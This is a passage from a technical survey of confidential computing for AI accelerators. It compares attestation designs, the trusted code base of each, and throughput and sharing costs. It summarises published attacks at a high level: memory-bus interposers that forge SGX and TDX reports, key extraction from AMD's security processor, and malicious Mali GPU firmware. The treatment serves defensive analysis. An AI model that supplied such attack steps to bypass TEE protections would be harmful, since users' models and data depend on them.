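| SGX-FPGA | Manufacturing variation in the FPGA | CPU enclave with a list of correct responses |

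SGX-FPGA has no stored key for an attacker to copy. But anyone who obtains the list of correct responses can imitate the board, so the list has to stay secret. The other designs use signing keys, so a user needs only public information to check a report.

NVIDIA's system resembles ITX's. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of security processors on the H100, each of which starts only after its firmware is checked. On some boards, the chain begins with a separate security chip. The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, and its permanent device identity key certifies the attestation key.

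To check an H100, a verifier program in the confidential virtual machine collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it requests the GPU's report and compares its 64 measurement records with reference values from another NVIDIA service.

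The H100 can sign evidence about itself without help from the CPU. It still needs a CPU TEE because its driver holds the session keys, whereas an ITX user agrees on keys directly with the CCU.

#### How many accelerators can do this?

Wang and colleagues examined the 44 accelerator devices used or simulated in the designs they surveyed and found no attestation on 34. Researchers had added basic attestation to another seven, mostly FPGAs. Only three had complete attestation mechanisms from their manufacturers: Huawei's Ascend 910A, Graphcore's GC200 and NVIDIA's H100.

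These numbers are more representative of research hardware than of the current market. Eighteen of the 34 devices are from NVIDIA, and most of those are older than the H100. The survey also calls the three complete mechanisms "deployed", which overstates the status of Graphcore's, since ITX ran on a development board. But the survey shows that many accelerator TEE designs rely on a proof of identity that their test hardware couldn't provide.

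### SAGE: attesting a GPU by timing it

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) tries to attest an NVIDIA A100, which it treats as having no hardware support for trusted execution. A program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code and is designed so that any tampering should either change the checksum or delay it.

1. A verifier in an SGX enclave on the same server sends the program to the GPU, along with a random challenge for each of the GPU's multiprocessors.
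2. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order that depends on the challenge, and mixes what it reads into the checksum. In each round, it also rewrites one of its own instructions based on the checksum so far.
3. The GPU combines the results from all its threads and returns a single checksum.
4. The enclave computes the same checksum and checks both the GPU's answer and how long it took.
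5. If both are right, the enclave and the GPU complete a key exchange that uses the checksum as a short-lived secret. The program then hashes the user's GPU kernel, so that the enclave can check it before the kernel runs.

An attacker might alter part of the program and keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To get the right checksum, the attacker would have to redirect every read of the altered part to the clean copy. The order of the reads is unpredictable, so the attacker would have to check each one, which takes time.

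The program must also leave no spare capacity for the attacker's extra work. It runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all 65,536 registers of each multiprocessor. An attacker who needs more has to use shared memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to respond, compared with four for a register.

#### Why SAGE needs an enclave

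Any fast enough computer can produce a correct checksum, so the checksum doesn't identify the GPU. SAGE therefore assumes that the program runs on the fastest GPU available and that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed.

The verifier also has to be close to the GPU. A message over PCIe takes about 500 nanoseconds, while internet delays are much longer and vary too much for a remote user to detect a small slowdown. The user therefore needs a trusted program on the server to time the GPU, and SGX lets the user verify that program.

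Ivanov and colleagues list as an advantage of SAGE that it doesn't depend on secrets embedded in hardware, since attackers have extracted such secrets before. SAGE needs no such secret in the GPU, but it still relies on one in the CPU, because SGX's own attestation uses it. SAGE also trusts the GPU driver and runtime, which run outside the enclave, so it doesn't remove the host from the TCB.

The timing argument also holds only if the checksum program is as fast as possible, since an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to hide changes. Ivanov and colleagues found this very difficult to ensure without NVIDIA's help, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its instructions. They also wanted an instruction for clearing the instruction cache, which the A100 lacks. SAGE is a useful fallback for older GPUs, but it would have to be retuned for a new GPU model.

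### Caliptra: an open root of trust

Much of NVIDIA's start-up process is secret. Caliptra is an attempt to make this part of a chip's design public. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* announced it in 2022 as a joint project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block with a public specification and open-source circuit designs and firmware, which manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and storage drives.

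Caliptra is an open root of trust that, like ITX, bases its certificates on DICE. Because its design is public, outsiders can check it for mistakes such as the chosen-firmware flaw, and manufacturers don't each have to design their own. But customers still have to trust the manufacturer to build the published circuit, and the rest of a GPU's firmware may still be secret.

The Caliptra project is still adding features. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the circuit design, and the program for an October 2026 industry summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) covers version 2.2. The program also lists a talk by Microsoft engineers on renewing a device's certificates without exposing its secrets, and one by Google and AMD engineers on how data-center operators and their customers could issue their own certificates to devices. The device would create a new key pair and prove that the pair belongs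 to its existing, attested identity. According to the program, Caliptra is expected to adopt this method.

It is harder to tell which accelerators contain Caliptra. Microsoft reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0, and Axiado offers it as an option in a control chip for servers. Wang and colleagues write that AMD plans to put open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra in future GPUs.

One candidate is the Instinct MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026. Converge Digest's *AMD’s Mark Papermaster* reported that AMD's MI400 series would support attestation under standards from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* lists a silicon root of trust among the chip's features but doesn't identify it as Caliptra.

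### Combining the CPU's and GPU's reports

A user of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. In the system tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the user checks a report from Intel TDX and another from the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software across many servers, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server and treats the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor".

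The user needs to know that the CPU and GPU reports describe the same machine. An attacker could show the user a valid CPU report from one server and a valid GPU report from another. If the software in the virtual machine didn't check its own GPU, it could then send the user's data to an unprotected GPU.

The reports therefore have to refer to each other. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that a CPU report can include data chosen by the virtual machine, which makes the following procedure possible:

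1. The user sends the virtual machine a new random number.
2. Software in the virtual machine requests a GPU report that includes the number. It also confirms that the report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session.
3. The software hashes the GPU report together with its own public key, and the CPU includes this hash in its signed report.
4. The user checks both reports and the hash, and then encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key.

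The second step depends on software in the virtual machine. The user can trust the result only because the CPU's report contains a measurement of that software.

#### If the CPU's report is false

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from CPUs. An attacker with such a key can run unprotected software and sign a report that describes it as an approved confidential virtual machine. If the attacker also includes the hash of a report from a genuine GPU, all of the user's checks will succeed.

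The user then sends the data key to the attacker's software. The GPU's security features don't help, because the attacker can read the data before it reaches the GPU. In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the virtual machine checks the GPU, but the GPU doesn't check the virtual machine.

A forged GPU report could also lead a genuine virtual machine to send its data to an imitation GPU. Combined attestation therefore fails if an attacker can forge either report. An ITX user relies only on the CCU's report, so a stolen CPU key would not help an attacker against that user, but a stolen CCU key would be just as damaging.

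Wang and colleagues also warn that if the CPU maker's attestation service passes on the GPU's evidence, it may learn which accelerators a customer uses and how they are configured. They suggest checking the CPU and GPU separately or using cryptographic proofs that hide these details. Separate checks would protect privacy, but the user would still have to bind the reports together and trust the CPU's key.

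### Using attestation to inform regulators

Attestation could also help AI developers prove facts about their work to a government or an auditor. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss three kinds of claim:

- **The amount of computation.** Meters on the chip would count clock cycles or another measure of activity, and a security module would sign the totals.
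- **The type of work.** Patterns of chip use and communication could help distinguish AI training from other computing.
- **Details of the model or data.** A program in a TEE could check whether a developer used a prohibited dataset or ran a required safety test, without revealing the model to the regulator.

*PAL*M* (2026) applies the third idea, proving properties of a model through attestation, to large generative models. It describes how a TDX report can cover data that the virtual machine adds while running, which could include a claim about the model's properties.

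Computation is easiest to count on a single chip, but one chip's total reveals little. A US executive order that is no longer in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many. A regulator would therefore have to add up signed reports from thousands of chips and know that none were missing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could split the work among several data centers or disguise it with irrelevant calculations.

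Checking the data is also difficult in a large cluster, because each accelerator may receive only part of the dataset. The host prepares the data and distributes it among the accelerators, so an accelerator's report would need to cover the whole job, as ITX's manifest does for its program. Otherwise, the regulator would also need evidence from the CPUs.

A cloud customer wants protection from the owner of the machine, but a regulator may need a truthful report from an owner who wants to falsify it. That owner could be a government with physical access to the chips and years to work on them, so attestation that is good enough for a hospital's cloud computing might not be good enough for an arms-control agreement.

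### What would show that device attestation is enough?

ITX shows that an accelerator board can create its own identity, sign a report and agree on keys without a trusted CPU, but it doesn't show how well the design would withstand a determined attacker.

The best evidence would come from independent researchers attacking a production accelerator while controlling everything on its host. They would need to try to extract the device secret, pass off older firmware as a newer version, and pass off one device's report as another's. The manufacturer would also have to show that it can update and revoke devices already in use. For large models, a group of accelerators would have to verify one another and agree on keys without a trusted CPU coordinating them.

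Combined attestation also relies on the accelerator's key, so if the researchers did extract that key, that alone wouldn't justify adding a trusted CPU. The case for the CPU would be stronger if trusted host software could detect attacks that don't show up in the accelerator's own report.

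## How much trusted code each design removes, and how each side has been attacked

A valid attestation report shows which code is running, but that code can still contain bugs. Taking the CPU out of the TCB should help because the CPU's side contains a lot of code and attackers have often broken it, but there is much less evidence about accelerators for comparison.

### What the user has to trust

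The table compares four designs, with line counts from the survey by Wang and colleagues. Every design also requires users to trust the manufacturers and their own computers.

| Design | Trusted on the host | Trusted elsewhere | Published line counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave with an untrusted driver (Graviton) | CPU and its firmware, application, runtime | GPU and its firmware | 0.3 million for gdev, an open-source runtime |
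| Enclave or confidential virtual machine with the driver (HIX, NVIDIA) | CPU and its firmware, application, runtime, driver; in a virtual machine, also the guest operating system | GPU and its firmware | 1.4 million for NVIDIA's kernel driver, 5.0 million for AMD's; 35,000 for Intel's TDX module |
| Accelerator alone (ITX, GuardAIn) | Nothing | Accelerator, any security chip beside it, and their firmware | None |
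| Separate controller (ccAI, HETEE) | With ccAI, the same as for a confidential virtual machine; with HETEE, nothing | Controller, accelerator and their firmware; with HETEE, also a small server with its own operating system and driver | The same driver counts; none for the controller |

NVIDIA's driver is 40 times the size of the TDX module, the Intel software that protects confidential virtual machines from the hypervisor. The guest operating system can be even larger. The survey lists 26 million lines of code for a confidential virtual machine in Portal, a design for Arm processors.

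Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines of code that NVIDIA added to its driver for confidential computing, about 0.7% of the driver. These include 3,070 lines for attestation, 2,547 for access control and 2,456 for encryption. Users have to trust the rest of the driver too, because a bug there could also expose the keys the driver holds.

The full count probably overstates the risk, though. The same driver also supports GPUs with no confidential mode, so some of its code never runs in a protected job. Drivers can also be smaller, as with Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs that has about 100,000 lines.

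#### The missing half of the comparison

The survey gives no line counts for accelerator firmware or for the firmware behind SGX, TDX and SEV. It names the trusted parts of accelerator designs, such as GuardAIn's task scheduler and ITX's security chip, but doesn't give their sizes. The comparison therefore includes the size of the driver that an accelerator-only design removes, but not the size of the firmware that the design relies on.

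That firmware may be large. GuardAIn's chip runs a small Linux kernel. The H100 has several security processors with their own firmware, and Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 commands from the interface that NVIDIA's driver uses to manage the GPU.

Users of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs already trust this firmware, so removing the driver and the CPU would shrink their TCB unless the GPU needed a lot of new code. GuardAIn adds only about 2,000 lines, some of them on the untrusted host.

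But the firmware would also have to handle malicious commands safely. In NVIDIA's design, the driver encrypts its commands with keys that the host doesn't have. If the driver were untrusted, an attacker could send the firmware any command the driver can send, in any order and with any arguments.

#### How dangerous is a large driver?

GPU drivers contain bugs that attackers can use. According to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. These exploits mainly attack the point where requests from ordinary software reach the privileged part of the driver.

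This evidence applies only partly to a confidential virtual machine. A malicious app on a phone can call the driver directly, but a hostile cloud provider has no program inside the virtual machine and has to attack the driver from outside, for example through memory the driver shares with the host. The Android record therefore doesn't show how many bugs such a provider could reach.

### Attacks on CPU TEEs through the memory bus

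Server CPUs encrypt main memory, but the memory modules are outside the processor's package. Someone who opens the server can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, trace the weakness to a trade-off between memory protection and memory size. SGX on PCs could detect tampering and replay, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. To support up to 1 TB, server processors omit those protections and use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone observing the encrypted traffic to an address can therefore tell when the same data is written there again.

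Three attacks published in 2025 used interposers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Researchers at the same universities then developed TEE.fail, which extended the work to newer memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

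| Attack | Target | Access and equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 | Extraction of a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard; under €50 | On SGX, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host's operating system; under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; theft of signing keys from software in an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

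Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but hobbyists can now afford these attacks. TEE.fail also worked on Intel machines that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, so a user checking for old firmware would have found nothing wrong.

#### What this means for GPU attestation

TEE.fail showed how a forged CPU report can undermine GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to pass off an unprotected machine as a TDX machine, then presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as that machine's own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without TEE protection.

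The GPU's report was genuine, so the researchers didn't have to break the GPU or steal its key. A key from one machine is enough, and the attacker can own that machine, so they don't need access to the victim's usual server. The harder part is getting the victim to send data to that machine. This is easy in blockchain networks that let anyone add a server, the study's main targets, but much harder in a data center whose operator is honest.

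#### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. It recommended additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM through an integrity mode available on some newer Xeon processors. Integrity checks detect changes to data, so they wouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read it.

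Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not fix the encryption in current CPUs. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

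Intel suggests platform owners identify their machines' certificates, so users can tell who controls a machine and how well the owner protects it. Some blockchain services have started to accept only listed CPUs or to check that a machine is in a secure data center. These precautions would stop a stranger with a stolen key.

The threat models of Graviton and ITX both include an attacker who can tamper with main memory, but the CPUs that NVIDIA's GPUs depend on don't withstand that attacker. Researchers at KU Leuven list data-center maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of physical access. Users of NVIDIA's GPUs therefore have to trust the cloud provider to guard its servers, although a TEE is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

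### Attacks on CPU TEEs that need only software

CPU makers can't dismiss every attack as physical. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind SEV-SNP's attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, as a cloud provider can.

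Like ITX, SEV-SNP ties its attestation key to the firmware version. But someone with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, so requiring the latest firmware doesn't protect users against forged reports.

The attack first gains control of AMD's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, then extracts the secret. AMD acknowledged the first stage and issued a security brief.

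Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues tested the H100 with a newer AMD processor, so the result doesn't show that their system is vulnerable. A cautious user could refuse attestation reports from Milan machines.

Software attacks have also exposed Intel attestation keys. *SoK: Understanding Designs Choices and Pitfalls of Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers exploited speculative execution (work that a processor does in advance and may discard) to steal the keys from the enclave that signs SGX reports.

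Other attacks reveal data without stealing a key. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google reported in 2026 that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines by observing shared hardware such as caches. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that software can prevent this by following Intel's side-channel guidance. For an AI service, that would mean checking all the software that handles a secret prompt on the CPU.

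These are only some of the known attacks. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX. They say these flaws require timely firmware and microcode updates.

### Attacks on accelerators

The clearest published example of an attack through accelerator firmware is *MOLE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2025), which targets Arm's Mali GPUs. *MOLE* examines GPU TEEs, such as StrongBox and CAGE, that keep the TCB small by protecting only the components their designers considered essential. StrongBox and CAGE both leave the driver untrusted. The attack exploits a microcontroller inside the GPU that these designs didn't protect.

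Mali GPUs don't check the signature on their microcontroller's firmware, so an attacker who controls the operating system can install a malicious version. Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, reports that this attack, called MOLE, could copy out more than 40 MB of data per second and change a model's results, with negligible slowdown. At that speed, copying a 1 GB model would take about 25 seconds. Hasan proposes authenticating the firmware to prevent the attack.

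MOLE shows that a smaller TCB is not always safer. The designers had removed the driver from the list of trusted components, but a component missing from that list could still read the data. ITX, GuardAIn and NVIDIA's H100 should resist this attack because they check firmware signatures.

A signature doesn't protect against bugs in the manufacturer's own firmware. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* describes GPU firmware that relies on an address stored in memory outside the TEE. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can change the address and corrupt the firmware's data. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

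Arawa's *CVE-2025-6573* (2025) lists a flaw in Imagination's GPU software that could leak information from a TEE. Its severity score of 9.8 is based on an attack over a network by someone with no special privileges. The score probably overstates how easy the attack is, because the description refers to kernel software already running on the device.

The most detailed public evidence on data-center GPUs is Gu and colleagues' study of the H100. They found exposed metadata and a possible way to reorder or repeat management commands, but didn't extract a user's model or data. They also cite attacks that inject code or exploit GPU caches or weak isolation between parts of a shared GPU. The attacker usually has to run programs on the victim's GPU, so these attacks matter most after someone has broken into the confidential virtual machine.

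### Are fewer components safer?

One argument for accelerator-only designs is that a system with fewer trusted components has fewer ways to fail. Several assumptions behind this argument need checking.

ITX and GuardAIn reduce the number of trusted components by removing the server's CPU, operating system and driver from the TCB, but some of the work moves to the components that remain. The accelerator has to manage keys and protect its own memory, and in ITX the compiler also makes decisions that a driver would otherwise make.

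**The removed components have to be a real source of risk.** The attacks on CPUs are good evidence that they are. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited memory encryption, and Shen and Qin attacked AMD's security processor. An ITX user would avoid all of these attacks because the user doesn't rely on a CPU's report. The attacks aren't evidence that the GPU driver's size is a risk, because none of them needed a bug in its 1.4 million lines.

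Li and colleagues also warn against comparing TEEs by code size. They accept that less code generally means fewer vulnerabilities, but point out that most commercial TEEs are closed-source and that researchers are building small operating systems for virtual machines in safer programming languages. The strongest argument for trusting the accelerator alone is therefore that it eliminates a second root of trust, the CPU's, which attackers have repeatedly broken.

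**A failure of the CPU has to be enough to expose the data.** It is in NVIDIA's design, and a failure of the GPU can expose the data too. Suppose that over some period the CPU's protection fails with probability *p* and the GPU's with probability *q*. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *pq*.

With made-up risks of 10% for the CPU and 5% for the GPU, the combined risk is 14.5%. An accelerator-only design would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 14.5%, almost three times the GPU's risk in the combined system. If the CPU's risk were only 1%, the combined risk would be about 6%, and the accelerator-only design would have to stay below that to be safer.

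The least certain assumption is that the accelerator does not become much riskier without a CPU enclave. An accelerator-only design loses the trusted driver that keeps the host from sending its own commands to the accelerator. ITX reduces this risk by fixing the program in advance, so the host has few commands to send, but GuardAIn's firmware has to process a queue of tasks that the host wrote. The argument for removing the CPU is therefore stronger for ITX than for GuardAIn, at least until someone has tested GuardAIn's firmware against hostile commands.

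The answer also depends on the attacker. The bus attacks make the CPU a large risk for a user who fears that the provider will open its servers. A user who trusts the provider's building security but not its software can discount those attacks, though not the one by Shen and Qin.

#### The short list of attacks on accelerator-only designs

Few outsiders have had a chance to attack an accelerator-only design. ITX ran on a development board and GuardNN on an FPGA prototype, and GuardAIn's source code isn't public. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 of 51 studies across the field had released their source code. By contrast, the servers in the TEE.fail study use commercial processors, and the researchers bought their equipment second-hand.

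The lack of known attacks on accelerator-only designs is weak evidence that they are secure, because few teams have tried to attack them, while CPU TEEs have had years of attention. If a design had a serious flaw that any capable team had a 50% chance of finding, the chance that ten independent teams would all miss it is 1 in 1,024, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. If no team had tried, the lack of known attacks would be no evidence at all.

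The long list of attacks on CPUs therefore doesn't show that accelerators are more secure. But a user who relies on an affected CPU is still exposed to those attacks, however little anyone knows about accelerators.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Manufacturers could start by publishing the firmware that manages memory and runs jobs on their accelerators, not just an open root of trust such as Caliptra. With that firmware, outsiders could count the trusted code, look for bugs and see how it handles commands from the host. Gu and colleagues also want NVIDIA to explain the registers that remain readable in confidential mode.

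Accelerators also need outside audits like those CPU TEEs have had. Gu and colleagues cite Google's 2022 review of AMD's security processor and its 2023 review of Intel TDX. An outside audit would be better evidence than a designer's own analysis, but it can't guarantee security. Shen and Qin broke the Milan version of AMD's security processor four years after Google's review.

The most useful test would give similarly skilled teams the same goals, time and budget to attack a commercial CPU TEE and an accelerator-only product. The teams would publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. They would need to report software and physical attacks separately, because users differ in how much they trust the physical security of the provider's data center.

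If the accelerator resisted attacks about as well as the CPU, trusting the accelerator alone would clearly be safer, because an attacker would have one target instead of two. If hostile commands from the host quickly broke the accelerator's firmware, that would be a good reason to keep a trusted driver in front of it.

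## What a trusted CPU does for an AI workload and what it costs to do without

A trusted CPU gives attackers another target, but it can also run the host software that most AI services use to prepare data, group requests and schedule the accelerator's work. An accelerator-only design has to move each of these jobs elsewhere or do without it.

### Who does the CPU's jobs

| Job | With a trusted CPU | With only a trusted accelerator |
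|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Software in the enclave or virtual machine | Each data owner, before encrypting the data |
| Joining data from several owners | Software in the enclave or virtual machine | Nobody, if the owners' records have to be matched |
| Tokenizing text | The serving software | The user's own computer |
| Batching requests from many users | The serving software | Nobody in GuardAIn; ITX could do it for a small, fixed group |
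| Compiling operations on demand | The framework and runtime | Nobody; the model owner compiles everything in advance |
| Sharing a device between tenants | Possible in Graviton; NVIDIA assigns whole GPUs | Nobody |
| Keeping state that the host can't roll back | Nobody, without extra trusted storage | Nobody, without extra trusted storage |

Cleaning is the easiest job to move, since a hospital can correct its own records before encrypting them. Joining is harder because neither of two hospitals can, on its own, match patients who appear in both datasets without seeing the other's records. ITX can train one model on both datasets, but Vaswani and colleagues propose using a CPU enclave to combine the data beforehand.

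Many chatbots also search a collection of documents before answering. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran such a search and its database inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, which slowed the search by 6% to 7%. Without a trusted CPU, the user's computer would have to do the search, or the host would see the query.

A trusted CPU doesn't automatically prevent rollback either. The host controls the disk of a confidential virtual machine and can restore an old copy, so both designs need a record that the host can't reset. Rollback matters for chatbots too. Dhar and colleagues suggest that a model could stop answering after a set number of queries, to keep users from copying it, but they don't explain where the chip would keep the count. If reloading the model reset the count, the host could get around the limit.

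#### Moving the jobs to other chips

Some of these jobs don't need a server CPU. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that serves language models without using the host's CPU after startup. A programmable network card receives and tokenizes each prompt and writes it directly into GPU memory. A program running permanently on the GPU forms the batches, manages memory and chooses each token.

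Blink also avoids compiling on demand. At startup, it records the GPU's work for many combinations of batch size and text length, then uses the closest match for each batch. The 650 to 1,000 recordings take up only 2 to 4 GB.

Siavashi and colleagues built Blink for speed, not security. The host still loads the model, and the network card handles prompts unencrypted, so a secure version would need a protected way to load the model and would have to trust the card. That version also couldn't run on NVIDIA's current confidential GPUs, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers from a network card to GPU memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

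### A chatbot with a secret model and many users

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to thousands of customers without revealing its model to the cloud provider. Vaswani and colleagues propose an "online mode" for ITX, in which an SGX enclave works alongside the IPU. They describe it mainly for training and say that inference could work in a similar way. For a chatbot, that would mean roughly the following:

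1. The company checks attestation reports from the enclave and the IPU, then sends its encrypted model to the enclave. Software in the enclave compiles the model and encrypts the resulting program with a new key.
2. Customers check the reports and send encrypted prompts to the enclave.
3. The enclave decrypts and tokenizes the prompts, combines them into a batch and encrypts the batch for the IPU.
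4. The IPU runs the model and returns encrypted results.
5. The enclave sends each customer only their own answer.

The IPU needs only one data key for any number of customers, and the enclave can prepare the next batch while the IPU is working. But anyone who breaks into the enclave can read every customer's prompts. Vaswani and colleagues left this mode for future work.

With Ascend-CC, the same service would run without the enclave. Each customer's browser would tokenize and encrypt the prompt, and the host would pass it to the chip. Each run uses one customer's key, so the chip has to process different customers' requests separately. This wastes much of its capacity, because an accelerator can use the same model weights for many requests at once.

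In the B200 study, eight confidential GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, produced 177 tokens per second for a single request and 5,717 for 128 simultaneous requests. With batching, each of the 128 users received only about 45 tokens per second, but the total was 32 times as high. Confidential mode reduced the total by only 5.4%. The ratio would be different on an Ascend chip, but giving up batching could clearly reduce throughput far more than encryption does.

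An accelerator could batch requests without a trusted CPU if its firmware decrypted each prompt with the right key and kept the answers separate. Blink shows that a GPU can handle the scheduling. Nobody appears to have combined GPU scheduling with an accelerator-only TEE, and the extra firmware would become part of the TCB.

Batching also weakens Ascend-CC's protection against a dishonest model owner. Without batching, if a malicious model copies a prompt into its output, only the customer who wrote the prompt can decrypt that output. In a batch, the model could copy one customer's prompt into another's answer, and the model owner could read it by posing as the second customer. An enclave that batches requests has the same problem unless someone trustworthy has inspected the model's code.

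### Do large models make sharing pointless?

Dhar and colleagues deliberately support only one tenant per chip. They found that Llama models used more than 90% of the Ascend 910A's 32 GB of memory, which leaves little room for another tenant. They also argue that sharing a chip would slow down chatbots, whose users expect quick replies, and conclude that sharing is irrelevant to modern AI.

This is a good argument for a large, popular model, but it depends on how much memory the chip has. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, which is half the memory of a 910A but only about 9% of the 183 GB available on a B200. Memory use can also overstate what a model needs, because serving software often reserves a fixed share of the GPU's memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. This cache grows in direct proportion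 to the text's length. Dhar and colleagues write that it grows with the square of the length, which is incorrect.

The argument is weakest for small or rarely used models. GPT-Neo-125M, which Dhar and colleagues also tested, has about 0.25 GB of weights. Several studies of ordinary, unprotected services describe the cost of giving every model its own GPU:

- *WarmServe* (2025) explains that large providers offer many models with fluctuating demand, so a fixed allocation leaves GPUs underused.
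- *SUN* (2026) adds that GPUs for unpopular models often sit partly idle while popular models have a backlog. Batching can't fix this, because it combines requests only for the same model.
- *RouterWise* (2026) uses an NVIDIA feature called MPS to run several models on one GPU, with a limit on each model's share of the computing power.
- *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that a system called SLINFER increased serving capacity by 47% to 62% by letting small and medium-sized models share hardware.

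Most of this sharing is between one provider's models, which is easier to protect than sharing between tenants who distrust each other. One trusted virtual machine could manage all of a provider's models, although these studies didn't test their methods on confidential GPUs. GuardAIn can't support even sharing between one provider's models, because it holds one model at a time.

Dhar and colleagues say that tenants can split a confidential NVIDIA GPU using a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, but Chrapek and colleagues say that confidential mode excludes this feature. Tenants can share a server that has several GPUs, though. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential tenants at once on a server with eight B300 GPUs. The server can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, so a tenant who needs three has to take four. Tenants also have to trust the host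 software that sets up the connections between GPUs, because attestation doesn't cover it.

A provider could instead run models one after another on a GPU, but loading a model in confidential mode can be slow. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on a B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several secure channels at once.

Small models can also run without an accelerator. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B entirely on CPUs with TDX. At small batch sizes, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs, but the CPUs' cost advantage had disappeared by a batch size of 128.

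### EnclaveX: keeping the administrator out of the virtual machine

A trusted CPU also brings ordinary server administration into the protected environment. Many companies use Kubernetes to manage software across their servers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its secrets. Hardware encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is using an authorized route.

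EnclaveX gives secrets to an approved application instead of the whole virtual machine:

1. The user sets a policy with a trusted service, which runs in its own TEE and holds the decryption keys.
2. The virtual machine starts with a special module in its operating-system kernel. The service checks reports from the virtual machine and the GPU, then gives the module a signing key.
3. The module hashes the AI application and signs the result.
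4. If the hash matches the policy, the service sends the keys to the application.

EnclaveX also disables the kernel's tools for copying out an application's memory. It relies on the virtual machine's existing encryption, so it added no measurable delay to inference. That reliance also leaves the kernel in the TCB, and an administrator who took control of the kernel could still read the application's memory.

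Attestation took about 1.16 seconds for the virtual machine and GPU, and another 0.015 seconds for a minimal test application. The researchers used a pre-production system, and their times exclude one step in verifying the CPU's report and the checks on GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognize.

An accelerator-only design has no virtual machine for an administrator to enter, but its users must accept whatever management functions the manufacturer puts in the firmware.

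### What confidential inference costs

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare language models running with and without protection on NVIDIA GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues tested an H100, Schambach and colleagues an H200, and Yin and Wang a B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports results for the B200.

| GPU and host | Model and serving software | Batch size or simultaneous requests | Loss of throughput |
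|---|---|---|---|
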